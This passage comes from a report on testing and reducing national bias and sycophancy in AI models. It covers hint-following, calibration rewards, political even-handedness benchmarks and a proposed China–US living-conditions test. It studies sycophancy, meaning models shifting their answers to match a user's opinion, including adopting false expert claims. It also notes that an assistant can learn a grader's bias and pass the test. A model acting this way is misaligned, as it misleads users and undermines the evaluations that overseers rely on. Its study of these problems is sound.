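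The training also makes models less responsive to correct hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on two small models, using right and wrong hints such as "I believe the answer is B". In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, right hints lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones. Teaching one version to take account of whether the hint was right mostly weakened its effect on both kinds of hint.

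A model may lose little by ignoring a user's politics, because disliking China is not evidence about how many people there have insurance. But it would matter if the model also learned to ignore the official software wages that a user quotes, or the fact that the user is a nurse. Gupta and colleagues tested only bare hints, so their result doesn't show whether that happens. They point to a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues, who made the hint right half the time and rewarded correct answers in both cases. The resulting models still performed well when the hint was right.

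The position of the hint also mattered. In training, Gupta and colleagues put every hint before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the four versions reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. People often put their opinion at the end, as in "China looks after its workers better, doesn't it?", so a developer should vary the hint's position in training.

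### Rewarding doubt and removing a lean

A developer can also reward a model for knowing how reliable its answers are. Suppose that the model gives a figure with a stated confidence *c*. A suitable reward takes the outcome (1 for a right figure, 0 for a wrong one) and subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score:

Reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

If the figure has a probability *p* of being right, then:

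Average reward = p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its probability of being right, *p*. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, its average reward is 0.36 when its stated confidence is 60 per cent, 0.27 at 30 per cent, and only 0.20 at 100 per cent. The reward must also depend on whether the answer is right, because otherwise the model could get a perfect score by giving absurd figures with zero confidence.

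Experiments with such rewards have used general knowledge and mathematics questions, so nobody knows how well the habit would carry over to questions about rural Chinese incomes. A developer would also have to check that readers understand the assistant's "probably" as roughly the percentage it stands for.

The closest work to removing a national lean is by Phan and colleagues, who trained a model against a partisan one. For each political topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one. It then rated the trained model's answers from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and answers rated 3 received the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so evasive answers received little reward. On a second set of prompts, they rewarded helpfulness alone. After about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B's score for consistent tone had risen from 20.9 to 61.5 per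 cent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent.

A developer could replace the left-leaning and right-leaning answers with pro-Chinese and pro-American ones. The midpoint would be a reasonable target for a question such as "Which country has the better political system?", but not for one about typical incomes, because the truth isn't halfway between "Americans earn more" and "Chinese people earn more". Phan and colleagues intend their method to change only how a model handles contested questions, not what it says about settled facts. Someone would still have to decide which questions about China and America are contested. Developers should base the reward on official figures wherever they exist, and apply the midpoint only to tone and value judgements.

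Bringing a model's average bias to zero may only balance one bias against another, so the results for each pair of countries also need separate checks. Bladon and Bent found that the chat version of Yi 1.5 leaned against China overall but favoured it over the United States. Baichuan 2 favoured China over Venezuela and Indonesia but leaned slightly against it in disputes with Western countries.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

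In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that uses paired prompts, in which a left-leaning and a right-leaning user make matching requests. Its main score, even-handedness, is the percentage of pairs in which the model treats both requests comparably. A pair would fail if the model wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. The test also records how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views. Anthropic runs similar evaluations before each launch.

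Fortune (2025) reported the first results, and Phan and colleagues later ran the public version on newer models:

| Company | Model, 2025 | Score | Model, 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 96% | Grok 4.3 | 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 89% | GPT-5.5 | 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 66% | – | – |
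| DeepSeek | – | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% |

The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the first set and a different model graded the second. The apparent collapse in Grok's scores could therefore come partly from the change of grader. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) also quotes Anthropic acknowledging that political bias has no agreed definition.

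OpenAI's test doesn't use pairs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
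- refusing without good reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than OpenAI's earlier models. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. These results are useful evidence about loaded wording, but the questions were in American English and the test did not include web search, which an assistant needs to find current wages.

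OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

Neither test checks whether the facts are right. A model could write two equally long and polished essays, one arguing that Chinese hospitals are best and the other that American hospitals are, invent every figure in both, and get full marks for even-handedness. A grader looking for equal depth might also see bias in honest answers. If one user asks for evidence that typical incomes are higher in America and another asks for evidence that they are higher in China, an honest assistant can help the first far more than the second. OpenAI's fourth fault avoids some of this problem because it applies only where several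 views are legitimate, but the grader still has to recognise those cases.

### A test for living conditions

A better test would start with questions that have official answers. For each question, the tester should fix the definition, year, source and acceptable range before asking any model. For example, the acceptable range for the ratio of American to Chinese median income at purchasing power parity might be 2.5 to 3.5. The test should include about as many questions where China leads as where the United States does, and a few where the countries are level, such as life expectancy in 2024. It should also include questions with no good answer yet, such as where patients wait longer, to see whether the assistant admits that there isn't one.

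The tester would then vary the question:

| Change | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|
| Reverse the claim (dual framing) | Keeps the same country ahead |
| Supply figures and swap the countries' names | Follows the figures |
| Add an admirer's or a critic's opinion | Keeps the same facts and confidence |
| Add a reliable source that corrects the assistant | Changes its answer |
| Ask in another language | Keeps the same facts and confidence |

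Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, offer a way to test how an assistant responds to a user's opinions. They asked 22 models 1,302 exam questions twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-5 adopted the false answer 4 per cent of the time, and the older GPT-4 did so 80 per cent of the time. They also measured confidence, which can show when a model keeps the right answer but becomes less sure of it. But a model that ignored every user would do very well because all the experts' claims were false, so a test about countries also needs users who are right.

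Native speakers should write the translations, because a model's translation may have its own political style. The tester should put opinions both before and after the question, because their placement can affect the results. Scoring the model's written answer is safer than scoring the probability it gives to the letters A and B, since Gupta and colleagues found that the two disagreed on up to a fifth of prompts.

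The basic test covers 100 claims in two framings, for three audiences and in two languages, with five repeats of each combination. That makes 6,000 answers, which is a small job for a developer. Some of the claims should stay secret so that developers can't train on them, and the figures need updating every year.

### One claim, scored

Take the claim "In 2025, a larger share of people had health insurance in China than in the United States." The assistant rates the claim and its reverse from −2 to +2, and the dual-framing formula turns the two ratings into a lean. The claim is true, so an accurate assistant would score +2 and −2, and the evidence justifies a lean towards China of 2. Subtracting 2 from the measured lean leaves the apparent bias. All the scores in this table are invented:

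| Who asks | Language | Claim | Reverse | Lean towards China | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | English | +1.6 | −1.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Admirer of China | English | +2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hostile American | English | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| No cue | Mandarin | +1.9 | −1.7 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

This assistant has a serious problem with sycophancy. It gives the admirer the right answer but comes close to telling the hostile American that the countries are equal. A test with only admirers would have missed the problem, because the admirer is right on this claim. The language of the question makes little difference.

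The −0.4 without a cue could reflect a bias against China or just doubt about the answer. Testing claims on which America leads can help show which it is. On typical incomes, the justified lean towards China is −2. An assistant that was only doubtful might score −1.6, an apparent bias of +0.4, which cancels the −0.4 on insurance. An assistant that was doubtful only when China led would score −2.0 on incomes, so its average bias over the two claims would be −0.2. Two claims are far too few to tell, but over a hundred, the effect of doubt should largely cancel out, leaving any national bias.

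The tester also asks which country is ahead and how sure the assistant is. Suppose China is ahead, and the assistant tells the neutral user "China, 80 per cent" but tells the hostile American "the United States, 60 per cent". The Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, so the cue has made the assistant wrong and badly calibrated.

Ratings can't detect omissions, so the test should include an open question such as "Is healthcare better in China?" The tester would first list the facts a fair answer needs, including insurance coverage and the share of costs that patients pay, then check which of them each user receives. Users with opposite politics should receive the same facts.

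### Why swapped names needn't get equal answers

Researchers often test for racial or gender bias by changing only a person's race or gender and expecting the same result. Choi and colleagues argue that this standard doesn't suit countries, because countries do behave differently.

If a tester changes "Is the murder rate higher in the United States than in China?" to "Is the murder rate higher in China than in the United States?", the correct answer changes from yes to no. Requiring the same answer to both questions would penalize an accurate assistant.

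An assistant should treat countries equally when the evidence about them is identical. To test this, the tester could describe an imaginary survey in which 95 per cent of people have insurance in one country and 92 per cent in the other, then swap the countries' names. The prompt should say that the survey is imaginary, or the assistant may reasonably object that the figures are wrong. If the assistant's average rating of how much better the leading country's coverage is drops from +1.9 when that country is the United States to +1.3 when it is China, the 0.6-point difference is due to the name alone.

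### When the judge has a lean

Software can check a figure against an official answer, but tone and omissions in longer answers require judgement. Developers usually leave this to another language model, which may be biased itself. Suppose an assistant's answers lean towards China by 0.2 in both English and Mandarin. If the judging model scores English answers as 0.3 less favourable to China than they are, and Mandarin answers as 0.3 more favourable, it would record −0.1 and +0.5. These scores would wrongly suggest that the assistant leans against China in English and towards it in Mandarin.

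If the judge made the same error everywhere, it would cancel out in comparisons between audiences or languages, but the estimate of the assistant's overall lean would still be wrong. Errors that depend on the language, or on whether the judge and the assistant come from the same company, don't cancel out.

Scores also depend on which model does the grading, because graders apply different standards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one said only that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the same pair. The two graders differed most when grading Llama 4. These differences aren't evidence that either grader favours a party or a country.

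The risk grows when the same model judges both training and testing, because the assistant can learn the judge's bias and then pass the test. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in testing, and other judges ranked the models in the same order. This agreement is reassuring, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

For country comparisons, the tester can give the judge the official figures, replace the countries' names with "A" and "B", and remove other clues such as "yuan" or "Weibo" where possible. Chinese and American readers should then check a sample of the judge's grades in each language. If the two groups disagree about whether an answer is fair, the tester should publish both ratings rather than an average, which would hide the disagreement.
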